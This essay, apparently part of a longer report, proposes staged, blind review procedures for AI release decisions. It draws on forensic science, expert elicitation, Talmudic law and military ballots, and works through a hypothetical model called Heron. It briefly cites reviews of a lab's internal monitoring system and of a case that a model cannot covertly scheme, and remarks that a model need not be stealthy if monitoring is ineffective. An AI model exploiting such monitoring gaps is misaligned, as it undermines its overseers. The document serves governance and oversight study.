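In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One of the Post's sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

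The story is mainly about pressure, since a party invitation contains no opinion about test results. Testers can also learn from the invitation which verdict the company has planned for, as they could from Heron's launch date. But the Post did not report that anyone had changed a verdict, and OpenAI has revised its procedures since then. The story is evidence that a company can signal a decision before the tests are done, but not of how this affected the testers' judgement.

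### Evaluators who work inside a company

A company can also let an outsider test its systems directly instead of only reading its reports. According to thezvi's commentary, a METR staff member tested the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its models' work inside the company and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

Working this closely with a company need not put much more pressure on an evaluator, because she is employed elsewhere. It can also give her much better information than a finished report would, for example by letting her read the original survey answers instead of a summary.

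Embedding an evaluator in the company may do less for independence of information, and could even harm it. An evaluator who reads internal messages and attends meetings will hear what the company's leaders think at about the same time as the staff do. Heron's first reviewer learned the chief executive's view because she was in the room. An embedded evaluator would have heard the same remark, while one working elsewhere from the test results would not. The embedded evaluator would have less reason to please the chief executive, but anchoring also affects people who have nothing to gain from agreeing.

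### What a documented case would need

None of these documents and episodes contains a clear case of a leader's early view changing a safety reviewer's verdict. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because to recognise such a case, an outsider would need to know what the reviewer thought before hearing the leader's view, when she heard it, and what she wrote afterwards. Companies usually publish only what she wrote. Thiokol's change of mind before the Challenger launch became public because investigators could question everyone who had been on the call.

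The survey at Anthropic comes closest to showing that leaders' views influenced a review. The company asked five respondents to clarify their answers, and the final tally counted none of them as thinking that the model met the threshold. But there is no sign that an executive had told them what to think. We know that the five answers changed in the count only because Anthropic kept the first ones and disclosed them in the model's system card.

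## Tests of blind, staged and independent review

Forensic laboratories, expert panels and courts have devised procedures for recording people's opinions before other opinions can influence them. Some procedures hide a colleague's verdict, while others delay it or change the order in which people speak. Tests may show that a procedure changes people's verdicts, as happened when Wilks's auditors heard the partner's view later. To find out whether the new verdicts are better, researchers need cases with a known right answer, which are much harder to find.

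### Sequential unmasking

In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, a staged review for DNA evidence. It is designed to stop examiners from reading a suspect's features into unclear evidence, the circular reasoning that contributed to the Mayfield error. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down what she finds before she receives the suspect's sample. She may change her description afterwards, but she must record the change.

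Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a record makes a biased change visible without preventing it. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, limits what the examiner may change once she has seen the suspect's sample. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let her add features but not delete any. It might also have her mark each feature green, yellow or red to show how certain she is. She could then revise doubtful features fairly freely, but the laboratory might forbid changes to those she had marked as certain, or require a blind review by another examiner.

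Dror and colleagues did not want to ban all revision, since an examiner can discover a real oversight by looking at the suspect's sample. Heron's reviewer might likewise learn from the chief executive about a failed test she had missed. The confidence rule seems the best of the three for separating such cases from deference, although an examiner who dislikes extra scrutiny could get round the rule by marking everything as doubtful.

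*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the method to expert decisions in general, including those with no suspect's sample to compare. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it, experts receive only information relevant to their task and always start with the evidence itself. They then receive the rest in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. For example, a pathologist would examine the body before hearing how the police think the person died. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who watches the camera footage before reading the witness statements.

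The three criteria can conflict. For example, a confession is highly relevant to a detective but also highly biasing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for weighing them. The analyst lists each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and notes any safeguards.

Most of the evidence for this is about changed decisions. Dror and Kukucka cite research in which people reached different decisions when the same information came in a different order. The 2015 letter proposes a procedure but does not test it. It mentions an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which one examiner who made a false match had substantially changed their first description of the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's. This is consistent with circular reasoning, but one error cannot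 show how many others the procedure would prevent.

Laboratories that have adopted staged disclosure report more about whether it is workable than about whether it improves accuracy. The FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Inspector General's findings on Mayfield. Costa Rica's forensic science department tried sequential unmasking, along with training and blind tests, in its questioned documents section. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), which describes a project the Justice Department had supported, says the results were good enough to serve as a basis for full-scale use. It gives no error rates, and adds that very few laboratories anywhere have implemented significant measures against bias.

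In *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, Forensic Science SA, a laboratory in South Australia, assessed the risk of bias in several disciplines and saw limited benefit in some further measures. It noted that laboratories' existing measures had slowed their work to varying degrees. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, finds it unclear how investigators could use the expanded procedure at all, since someone has to tell them why they are going to a scene.

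Staged disclosure also needs a person who reads everything first and decides what the examiner will see. CSAFE's *A Study on Improving Forensic Decision Making* describes a case manager model, in which managers know the full context and give analysts only what a particular task requires. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, uses case managers as a buffer between analysts and the people who request tests. This role carries considerable power, as does that of the drafters who decide which of Heron's tests belong in an appendix. A manager who wants a particular answer could withhold information, and the examiner may never find out.

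### Blind verification

Houston's firearms examiners use microscopes to judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. A second examiner checks each comparison and can normally see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. Since November 2015, their laboratory has hidden these from the second examiner in about one case a month. A manager compares the two results after both examiners finish. If the results differ, the examiners discuss their reasons. If they still cannot agree, a third examiner judges the evidence independently.

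*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8 of the first 40 blind verifications (20%) led to a discussion between the two examiners. Each pair reached agreement without a third examiner.

Disagreement seems to have been much rarer when the second examiner knew the first verdict. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) followed 51 invented cases that a laboratory had disguised as real ones. After a formal policy on disagreements took effect in 2018, only one discussion arose because the two examiners reached different conclusions. At least 26 of the 51 cases date from after 2018, so the rate was at most about 4%. The laboratory had made many of the cases hard on purpose, which should have produced more disagreement.

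The gap between 20% and 4% would be expected if knowing the first verdict discourages people from challenging it, but this was not an experiment. Managers chose the cases for blind verification and may have picked ones where disagreement was more likely. The examiners also knew that those verifications were blind.

Verifiers who know the first verdict also sometimes challenge it. Kelley, Murrie and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Fingerprint Processing*, studied 2,536 cases over two years at the same laboratory, as a baseline before any change to blind verification. Of the cases that a second examiner checked, 7% went to a discussion, and the verifier's opinion prevailed 72% of the time. For 22 prints, the pair changed an exclusion, meaning that the print was not the suspect's, to an identification. The share of cases that went to discussion ranged from 1% to 11% across the 12 examiners, so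 a company that relied on one particular colleague to object might be relying on the wrong person.

These are all rates of disagreement, and more disagreement does not always lead to more accurate verdicts. In the one dispute that Neuman and colleagues describe, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive and the second said that they came from the same gun. After discussing it, they reported "inconclusive", although the bullets had come from the same gun. The section's manager still thought the final answer appropriate, because the bullets were so distorted that nobody should have been sure. That may be right, but the discussion replaced a correct answer with an inconclusive one, and the case would still count as a success if reviews were judged by how many disputes were settled amicably.

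Better evidence on accuracy comes from a test in which fingerprint examiners judged pairs of prints whose source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. When the researchers checked how other participants had judged the same pairs, they found that independent second judgements would have exposed every false match and most of the missed matches. If examiners' mistakes were unrelated, two people would both miss a true match only about 0.6% of the time (0.075 × 0.075), but some prints are hard for everybody.

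That test supports having an independent second examiner instead of none. It did not compare a blind second examiner with one who knew the first verdict, which is the comparison that matters for Heron. Among Langenburg and colleagues' specialists, those who knew an earlier conclusion made fewer mistakes, which is some evidence against blinding.

Blind verification takes more work than ordinary checking because the second examiner has to repeat the examination without the first one's notes. A laboratory also needs a rule for disagreements. Under one policy collected by NIST, the US standards institute, the laboratory sends a disputed print to all the other examiners and then reports the most conservative conclusion. In forensic work, that is usually the one least likely to incriminate someone wrongly.

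### Disguised test cases

Houston's invented cases measure accuracy during ordinary work. Staff who do not do the testing make up a suspect and a crime, prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it as if it came from the police. By the end of 2018, Hundl and colleagues had results for 861 disguised tests in six disciplines, not counting the 40 blind verifications. Every result was satisfactory, and analysts had spotted 51 of the 861 tests, about 6%.

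"Satisfactory" was a lenient standard, though. In firearms work it included inconclusive answers, which examiners gave in 40.3% of comparisons even though each had a correct answer (same gun or different guns). When the evidence came from different guns, they failed to say so 74% of the time. They never declared a false match or a false exclusion, partly because they declined to answer. A safety reviewer who has to approve or block a release cannot avoid errors this way.

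The tests also exposed faults in procedure. In one case, an analyst copied only part of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on a drug package. The laboratory changed its procedures after each case. Blinding the second reviewer would not have helped with a request that neither person had noticed, or with Anthropic's misconfigured filters.

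The tests were hard to disguise. Analysts recognised early ones because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts who spot a test receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar.

Blind testing seems worth the effort, because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. Their programme tests about 5% of the caseload, and they estimate that it needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies cost almost nothing in most disciplines but nearly $29,000 for toxicology in 2018. The legal article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through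 Blind Testing* concedes that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find the programme hard to copy.

### Separate estimates before discussion

Expert panels usually estimate quantities instead of declaring matches. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, and may never meet. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the experts' reasons, and the experts answer again.

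The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert studies the question and gives a first estimate, the group compares estimates and reasons, and each expert then gives a second estimate. A formula combines the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree on a joint answer. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a panel used the protocol to rank emerging issues and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

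Experts who use IDEA to estimate a number usually give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, this reduces overconfidence, and the protocol also includes measures against anchoring and dominant members. Heron's reviewer might have written 4, 9 and 6. Even if the discussion had then lowered her best guess to 4.5, the board would have seen from an upper bound of 9 how worried she still was.

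Researchers have compared Delphi with ordinary meetings by asking both kinds of group questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed these comparisons in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that simply talked in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Compared with the plain average of separate estimates, Delphi groups were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

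A later experiment, Graefe and Armstrong (2011), found a weaker effect. It had 227 people answer ten factual questions in ordinary meetings, Delphi groups or other formats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats overall, although Delphi groups did better than meetings on two questions and about equally well on the rest. Participants liked talking face to face more than communicating through a computer.

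That result is a good reason not to expect much from a change of format. But the questions did not depend on facts that only some members knew, and no member had a product to launch. Separate estimates should help most when a powerful person would otherwise dominate the discussion, and an experiment on strangers answering trivia questions does little to test that.

Most of the evidence on IDEA comes from people who developed or use it. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, whose authors helped develop the protocol, credits it with accurately predicting which research findings would hold up when others repeated the work. The horizon scan's organisers note that it did well against prediction markets in early studies. Most advocates of staged review have no such results on accuracy, but neither result shows that the same experts would have done worse in a normal meeting.

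For the last step, the protocol recommends averaging the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* calls the evidence mixed on whether this works as well as combining each expert's full range of probabilities.

The main extra demands are a second round of estimates and a facilitator to run the process. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) attributes the slow uptake of structured methods to a lack of examples showing that people can use them under tight deadlines.

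### Speaking order

Under the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, the most respected judge speaks first in disputes about money or ritual purity, but in capital cases the judges begin "from the side", where the junior members sit. According to a note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7*, the senior judge speaks last because his authority might otherwise sway the juniors. Other rules in the chapter, which Danby (1919) translated in *Tractate Sanhedrin*, are also more cautious about capital cases. They require 23 judges instead of three, and a majority of two to convict but only one to acquit.

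A related text, the Tosefta, covers influence that has already occurred. As Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36* explains, a teacher and his student count as a single vote in a capital case because the teacher influences the student's opinion. The double-counting model treats a reviewer who simply repeats her leader's view the same way. The scholar Rav nevertheless let a teacher instruct his student about a case and then judge alongside him. According to the Talmud, some students needed Rav's knowledge of the law but did their own reasoning, so their votes could count separately. A chief executive who gives reviewers facts without an opinion about release relies on much the same distinction.

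At least one court seems to have had junior judges speak first in cases other than capital trials. Rav recalled speaking first in the court of Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, the leading authority of his time, and Steinsaltz's *Sanhedrin 36a-b* (2017) notes that capital trials had ceased by then.

The Talmud defends the rule with biblical verses and the argument about deference, not with evidence of better verdicts. Experiments do support the idea that order matters. Davis and colleagues (1988) polled six-person mock juries in which three members leaned towards guilty and three towards not guilty. When the first three votes were all the same, they could sway the next juror. But the case was ambiguous and had no correct verdict, so the researchers could not measure how voting order affected accuracy.

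Having juniors speak first also doesn't stop them from copying one another. If the first junior is wrong and the second defers to him, a cascade can begin before the senior judge speaks. The order also doesn't help if everyone already knows what the senior person thinks. Even if Heron's chief executive had spoken last at a meeting on Friday, the reviewers would still have heard the remark on Wednesday.

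### Secret ballots

Rank is a problem for US military courts because a panel may include a colonel and a lieutenant. Under the United States Code's *Art. 51. Voting and rulings*, the members vote by secret written ballot. The junior member counts the votes and the president of the court checks the count. The members discuss the case before they vote, so the colonel can still persuade the lieutenant, but the secret ballot protects an unpersuaded lieutenant's freedom to vote against the colonel.

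The best support for secrecy is that Asch's students made fewer errors when they wrote their answers privately, but this evidence is limited to a question with an obvious answer.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) found a similar effect in a real institution. In 1993 the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings several years after they took place. Once officials knew that outsiders would eventually read their words, they became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Meade and Stasavage measured dissent, not the quality of the decisions. Their result contrasts with the Elevidys case, where publication probably helped the FDA's reviewers hold their ground. This is a guess, but publication may protect someone who has written a detailed technical argument more than someone speaking in a discussion.

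Secret ballots make it harder to follow up on a safety concern. If one anonymous reviewer out of five votes to block a release, nobody can ask her what she noticed. A company could require written reasons with each ballot, but in a small team the reasons would often reveal who wrote them.

### Which influences each procedure blocks

The procedures differ in which of the influences on Heron's reviewers they would have stopped.

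| Procedure | Anchoring on the leader's view, or learning from it | Wish to please the leader | Copying another reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure | Blocked until the first verdict is on file | Weaker in the first verdict, unless the reviewer can guess the leader's view | Blocked only if colleagues' verdicts also come later |
| Blind verification | Blocked only if the leader's view is hidden too | Blocked only if the leader's view is hidden too | Blocked |
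| Delphi and IDEA | Blocked in the first round, if the leader has not spoken | Weaker in every round, because answers are anonymous | Blocked in the first round |
| Juniors speak first | Blocked for those who speak before the leader | Still present, because the leader is listening | Not blocked |
| Secret ballot after discussion | Not blocked | Largely blocked | Votes hidden, but not arguments |

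Blind verification as laboratories practise it would not have been enough for Heron. It hides one examiner's verdict from another, but Heron's second reviewer could still have known what the chief executive wanted. A secret ballot protects a reviewer who privately disagrees, but it does not help one whose judgement has already shifted.

Staged disclosure and separate first estimates come closest to covering all three columns, if they start before the leader speaks. The evidence that they improve accuracy is uneven. There is modest evidence that Delphi outperforms ordinary meetings, while support for sequential unmasking comes mainly from studies showing that information changes judgements.

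A laboratory like Houston's could test blinding directly by sending half of its disguised cases to verifiers who see the first examiner's verdict and half to verifiers who don't, then counting the wrong verdicts each group misses. But good examiners make few outright errors. Houston's firearms section completed 51 disguised cases in five and a half years without a false match or false exclusion, so this test would have had no wrong verdicts to count. Researchers would need to pool cases from many laboratories, or plant mistakes in the first examiner's verdicts and compare how often each group catches them.

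## A staged review procedure for an AI release

Heron's company could have preserved its second opinion without giving anyone a new veto by collecting the reviewers' verdicts before they heard the chief executive's remark and keeping them on file. A procedure for doing this would have seven steps. Some come from published proposals for auditing AI companies or reviewing their safety claims. The others are inferred from experiments and cases in other fields, and nobody knows how well they would work for an AI release.

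| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Friday before the results | The company fixes the criteria and the consequences of failing them | Published proposals |
| Monday and Tuesday | Reviewers receive the evidence without a draft conclusion | Partly published, partly inference |
| Wednesday morning | Each reviewer files a dated verdict with a probability and reasons | Separate verdicts published, their format an inference |
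| Thursday | Reviewers read the chief executive's view and reasons | Inference |
| Friday morning | Reviewers may revise, and the company keeps both versions | Existing practice at METR |
| Friday afternoon | The chief executive decides, and gives written reasons for departing from a verdict | Inference from spaceflight and medicine |
| Friday afternoon | The board receives both versions | Full reports to the board published, first versions an inference |

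The company also needs people whose job is to challenge management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework a score of 10% on this point. Amazon's senior leaders read a report on a model's safeguards before they decide on its release, but the framework does not clearly require anyone to challenge them.

### Criteria and evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge AI companies by criteria they set in advance. Auditors could also register their questions, measures and standards for success before they know any results, as scientists do, so that nobody can change the test to fit the results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company decide before a review which failings would delay which actions.

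On the Friday before Heron's results arrive, the company writes down that a score of 5 or more from either reviewer blocks a public release. It also writes down what happens if the testers run out of time, which nobody had planned for in the original week. Reviewers must then treat the missing tests as unknown rather than passed, and the company may release a blocked model to selected customers while the testers finish.

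Reviewers without such criteria have to invent their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. If Heron's two reviewers each had to write a definition, they might disagree about it even if they agreed about the model.

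Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers estimate the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of the case before reading the developer's assessment of either. Reviewers of AI companies have usually started from the company's document, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

For Heron, a coordinator with no stake in the launch date assembles the evidence, much as case managers do in some forensic laboratories. Both reviewers get the full test results, a description of the model and its intended users, and a list of unfinished tests. The coordinator removes the draft's risk rating and lists everything else held back. The chief executive can contribute facts at this stage, such as the safeguard repair engineers made on Tuesday night. Reviewers can ask for more evidence without the chief executive's permission, which Columbia's engineers could not do. If a company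 refuses such a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it.

### Verdicts, disclosure and revision

On Wednesday morning, before the product meeting, each reviewer files a verdict alone. Barrett and colleagues recommend individual judgement before group discussion to protect against groupthink. The first reviewer scores Heron's risk at 6, with a range from 4 to 9, and estimates a 40% chance that the untried half of the safeguard tests will reveal a serious failure. The range and the probability come from the IDEA protocol. The second reviewer scores the risk at 5. Both give reasons and sign their verdicts. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

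At the same time, the chief executive files a sealed note giving a risk score of 3 and estimating a 10% chance of a serious failure. If the chief executive saw the verdicts before writing the note, the verdicts could influence it, and the board would again lack independent opinions.

On Thursday the reviewers read each other's verdicts and the drafters' full assessment and discuss them, but neither changes her score. They read the chief executive's note only after this discussion. In it, the chief executive points out that a similar safeguard on the previous model survived six months of public use. The reviewers had this fact on Tuesday but gave it little weight. Both now move their scores 30% of the way towards the chief executive's, the first from 6 to 5.1 and the second from 5 to 4.4.

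Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company comment on an auditor's draft findings at fixed points and keeping those comments on record. Treating the chief executive's opinion the same way is a small extension of their proposal.

The company has to decide in advance which verdict counts. If only the first verdict counted, reviewers could not use anything they learned from the chief executive. If only the revised verdict counted, a persuasive chief executive could remove a block without the result showing it. A reasonable compromise is to count the revised verdict but require any reviewer whose score crosses 5 to name the fact or argument that changed her mind. The second reviewer names the earlier safeguard's record. The first reviewer replies that this record is less reassuring because the previous model was less capable, and her score of 5.1 still blocks a public release.

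Keeping both versions of a review also lets readers see which findings did not change. METR's original and updated reviews of Anthropic's section on automated research both found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so Anthropic's expected corrections did not remove the main criticism.

First versions can also record doubts that a team later forgets. Each of Barrett's colleagues read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down initial concerns. At the end of the project, the team returned to that list and found several significant points it had not developed in six weeks of structured work. One was that a model does not need to be stealthy if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Heron's coordinator should therefore check on Friday that the final verdicts address every doubt in the first ones.

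### The decision and the board

The chief executive can now wait for the remaining tests, release Heron to selected customers, or overrule the first reviewer. Suppose the chief executive overrules her, releases Heron to the public on Friday as in the original week, and writes that the earlier safeguard's record outweighs the missing tests. That would be about as open as Griffin and Marks were when they overruled their reviewers.

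Schuett warns that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear, which is why internal auditors report to the board directly. An auditor should therefore send the whole file to the board. Brundage and colleagues likewise want boards to receive full audit reports, even when outsiders see only a summary.

Heron still reaches the public on the same day. The directors were previously told only that the reviewers agreed. They now have the scores from Wednesday (6 and 5) and Friday (5.1 and 4.4), along with the chief executive's reasons, and can ask why the remaining tests could not wait until the following week.

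### When the leader knows the model best

A chief executive who has talked to the engineers and seen a dozen launches may understand Heron better than either reviewer. The staged procedure uses this knowledge by giving reviewers the chief executive's facts before their first verdict and the chief executive's opinion afterwards. The reviewers may give that opinion too little weight, since people who have committed to an answer tend to discount advice.

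In the double-counting model, giving the leader's view too little weight often adds little error. If the leader and the reviewer are equally accurate, a reviewer who gives the leader's view a weight of 0.3 has an error variance of 0.58s, compared with 0.5s at the best weight of 0.5, where s is the variance of the reviewer's own errors. The increase is much larger if the leader's errors are typically half the size of the reviewer's. The variance is then 0.51s at a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.2s at the best weight of 0.8. But the chief executive makes the decision and can still rely on his or her own more accurate view.

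The reply is weaker for knowledge that can't be written down as a fact. An experienced leader may sense that a set of results looks wrong without being able to explain why, and the reviewers would hear this only on Thursday. A leader's choice of facts can also reveal an opinion. If the chief executive submits five reassuring facts about Heron and no worrying ones, the reviewers will infer that the chief executive favors releasing it.

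### Guessing the view anyway

Reviewers can infer what the company hopes for from launch dates and public promises, and in a small team everyone knows how the chief executive thinks. The procedure can still usefully withhold the chief executive's reaction to the test results. Most chief executives want to launch most of their models, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about Heron's test results from knowing that the chief executive wants to launch it. She learns more from hearing that the chief executive saw a chart of the results and said "Looks fine".

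A company can also make its public statements conditional, for example by promising to release Heron once it passes review. It can bring in a reviewer from outside the team, who will be less familiar with the chief executive's habits but can still learn the chief executive's views from public interviews.

None of this does much to counter reviewers' wish to please. Fear of delaying the launch can bias a reviewer towards approval even if she never hears a remark about the chart. The company should at least find out how often the blinding fails. When each reviewer files her first verdict, she could write down anything she has heard about the chief executive's opinion and guess the score in the sealed note. Asking only whether the chief executive favours release would be a poor test, because "yes" would nearly always be right. If the reviewers' guesses are often close to the score, the company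 should stop calling their verdicts blind.

### Delay and urgent releases

Heron's staged review fits into the same week as the original one only because the reviewers have just a day or two for the evidence. A thorough review takes far longer. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round, with six people each working one day a week for three months. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major release every 110 days, so a three-month review would take up most of the time between releases.

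The depth of the review accounts for most of the time it takes. Staging adds the time to write a first verdict and, if the chief executive is impatient, a day or two when they must stay silent. It might also save time. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing information, instead of filling the gaps themselves.

Schuett argues that rushing is expensive too, and gives the example of Alphabet, whose shares lost about $100 billion in value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is not very persuasive here, because Bard's mistakes embarrassed the company without endangering anyone, and a company that waits may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance when the new release fixes a weakness that attackers are already using.

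For urgent cases, the company could use a short form in which each reviewer writes down a score and one paragraph of reasons before anyone speaks. This takes about ten minutes, which is long enough to record that the tests are incomplete, though not to find a subtle fault in a safeguard. The short form would also suit decisions to use a model inside the company, where reviews can last only a day. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose two new bodies for such decisions, a team and an overseeing board. The team could assemble the evidence and the board's members could file the verdicts, though Stix and colleagues do not suggest this division.

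### Missing context

A reviewer who sees raw results without the drafters' explanation may misread them. She may not know that one alarming test used an old version of a safeguard, or that another is known to be easy to pass, so she needs to be able to ask questions. When METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report, it followed up on Anthropic's arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, both in writing and in conversation. Heron's reviewers could send questions to the engineers through the coordinator, who would pass on the factual answers and remove any opinions about release.

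Reviewers need context about the system more than they need the drafters' conclusion. Barrett and colleagues could read all of DeepMind's published argument but couldn't tell which tools the model would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Heron's reviewers can have all this information on Monday without learning anyone's verdict.

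Separating an argument from its conclusion is harder. If the drafters explain why the laboratory results matter less than they seem to, the reviewer can tell which way they lean. If they leave the explanation out, she may spend a day working it out. The coordinator also has to decide what counts as an opinion, and a bad decision could slant the review. A company that tried a complete evidence-first review would be experimenting, because Barrett and colleagues did not test one. All six had read DeepMind's case before they began their analysis.

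### Pay, dismissal and the choice of reviewers

Hiding the chief executive's view from reviewers doesn't change who chooses, pays or dismisses them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. A reviewer who believed Balesni might soften even a sealed verdict, whoever is right.

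External evaluators face pressures too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate it from inside, and that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which incentives of this kind biased findings in management's favour.

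Brundage and colleagues want audit contracts under which payment never depends on the result, but add that an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They list other sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

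A board could go further and choose the two reviewers for each release by lot from a list it has approved. It could also require its consent before anyone dismisses a reviewer. Both proposals are inferences, and they would take some power from the chief executive, which staging alone does not.

Staging gives reviewers slight protection. If the company dismisses the first reviewer a month after she scored Heron at 6, her dated verdict is at least available to a court or a journalist. But the chief executive can also see from the file who objected. And a chief executive who can choose the reviewers doesn't need to influence them. If both reviewers would have scored Heron at 4 anyway, their scores will be sealed, dated and independent, but the choice of reviewers will have determined the result.

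### Staging as a ritual

Staff may follow all seven steps and still defeat their purpose. A cautious reviewer could file a first verdict of "some concerns", with a range from 2 to 9, which would fit whatever the chief executive thinks. The chief executive could explain every departure with the same sentence about benefits outweighing risks. Schuett expects staff to be tempted by box-ticking whenever an honest assessment might force an expensive pause. Homewood and colleagues add that a review can become box-ticking when a company's commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them.

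Specific predictions make this harder. "A 40% chance that the remaining tests will reveal a serious failure" will look more or less sensible in a fortnight, once the results are in, but "some concerns" is too vague to judge that way. An internal auditor can also check whether reviewers filed their verdicts before anyone opened the note. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves.

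But timestamps show only the order in which people filed their documents, not whether they thought carefully first. To judge that, the board has to read the reasons, and its patience is limited. Schuett notes that directors can suffer "assurance fatigue" when they receive reports from many uncoordinated sources. A company that releases a dozen models a year might do better to send its board a one-page comparison of first and final scores, attaching the full file for any release where a verdict crossed the approval threshold between the two.

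### Counting revisions

The procedure also produces data on the leader's influence. The company can use Yaniv and Kleinberger's formula to calculate how much weight each reviewer gave the leader's view. Both of Heron's reviewers gave it a weight of 0.3.

Revisions on a single release can't show whether reviewers are deferring to the leader, but a pattern over many releases might. If revisions were equally likely to go in either direction, at least nine out of ten revisions would move towards the leader's score only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern would still have innocent explanations. The leader may have good reasons, and a reviewer whose first score was extreme will often move back towards the middle, where the leader's score may be.

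To help tell these apart, the company could check whether reviewers move as far towards a colleague who disagrees with them as they do towards the chief executive. It could also check whether they move further when the chief executive wants to release a model than when he or she wants to hold it back.

A leak can make these figures look better than they should. Suppose the first reviewer hears "looks fine" on Tuesday and files a 4.5 instead of a 6. If she then leaves her score unchanged on Friday, the company will calculate a weight of zero. The company therefore has to consider the revisions together with the reviewers' guesses about the sealed note.

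Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. For sign-off reviews, a company should calculate this agreement only from the reviewers' first verdicts, because hearing the chief executive's view can also make reviewers agree.

### Cases with known answers

Revisions show how much reviewers changed their judgments, but not whether the new judgments are more accurate. To check accuracy, the company needs to ask reviewers questions it can later answer. "Will Heron cause a catastrophe?" is a bad question, because the answer will almost certainly be no whether or not the review was careful. A better question is what the unfinished safeguard tests will find, since the testers can complete them.

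The Brier score measures the accuracy of such predictions. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the first reviewer lowers her probability of a serious failure from 40% to 30% after reading the note. Her score worsens from 0.36 to 0.49 if the tests reveal one, and improves from 0.16 to 0.09 if they don't. Averaging the change over many predictions would show whether the chief executive's opinions make reviewers more accurate.

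The company can also test reviewers on old releases by giving them the file as it stood before the decision and asking them to predict what outside testers later found. Staff may remember the findings, so files from another company or invented files with planted faults would work better. Brundage and colleagues propose a related check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. This check would be most informative if the second auditor did not know the first one's conclusion.

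### Randomly assigning reviewers
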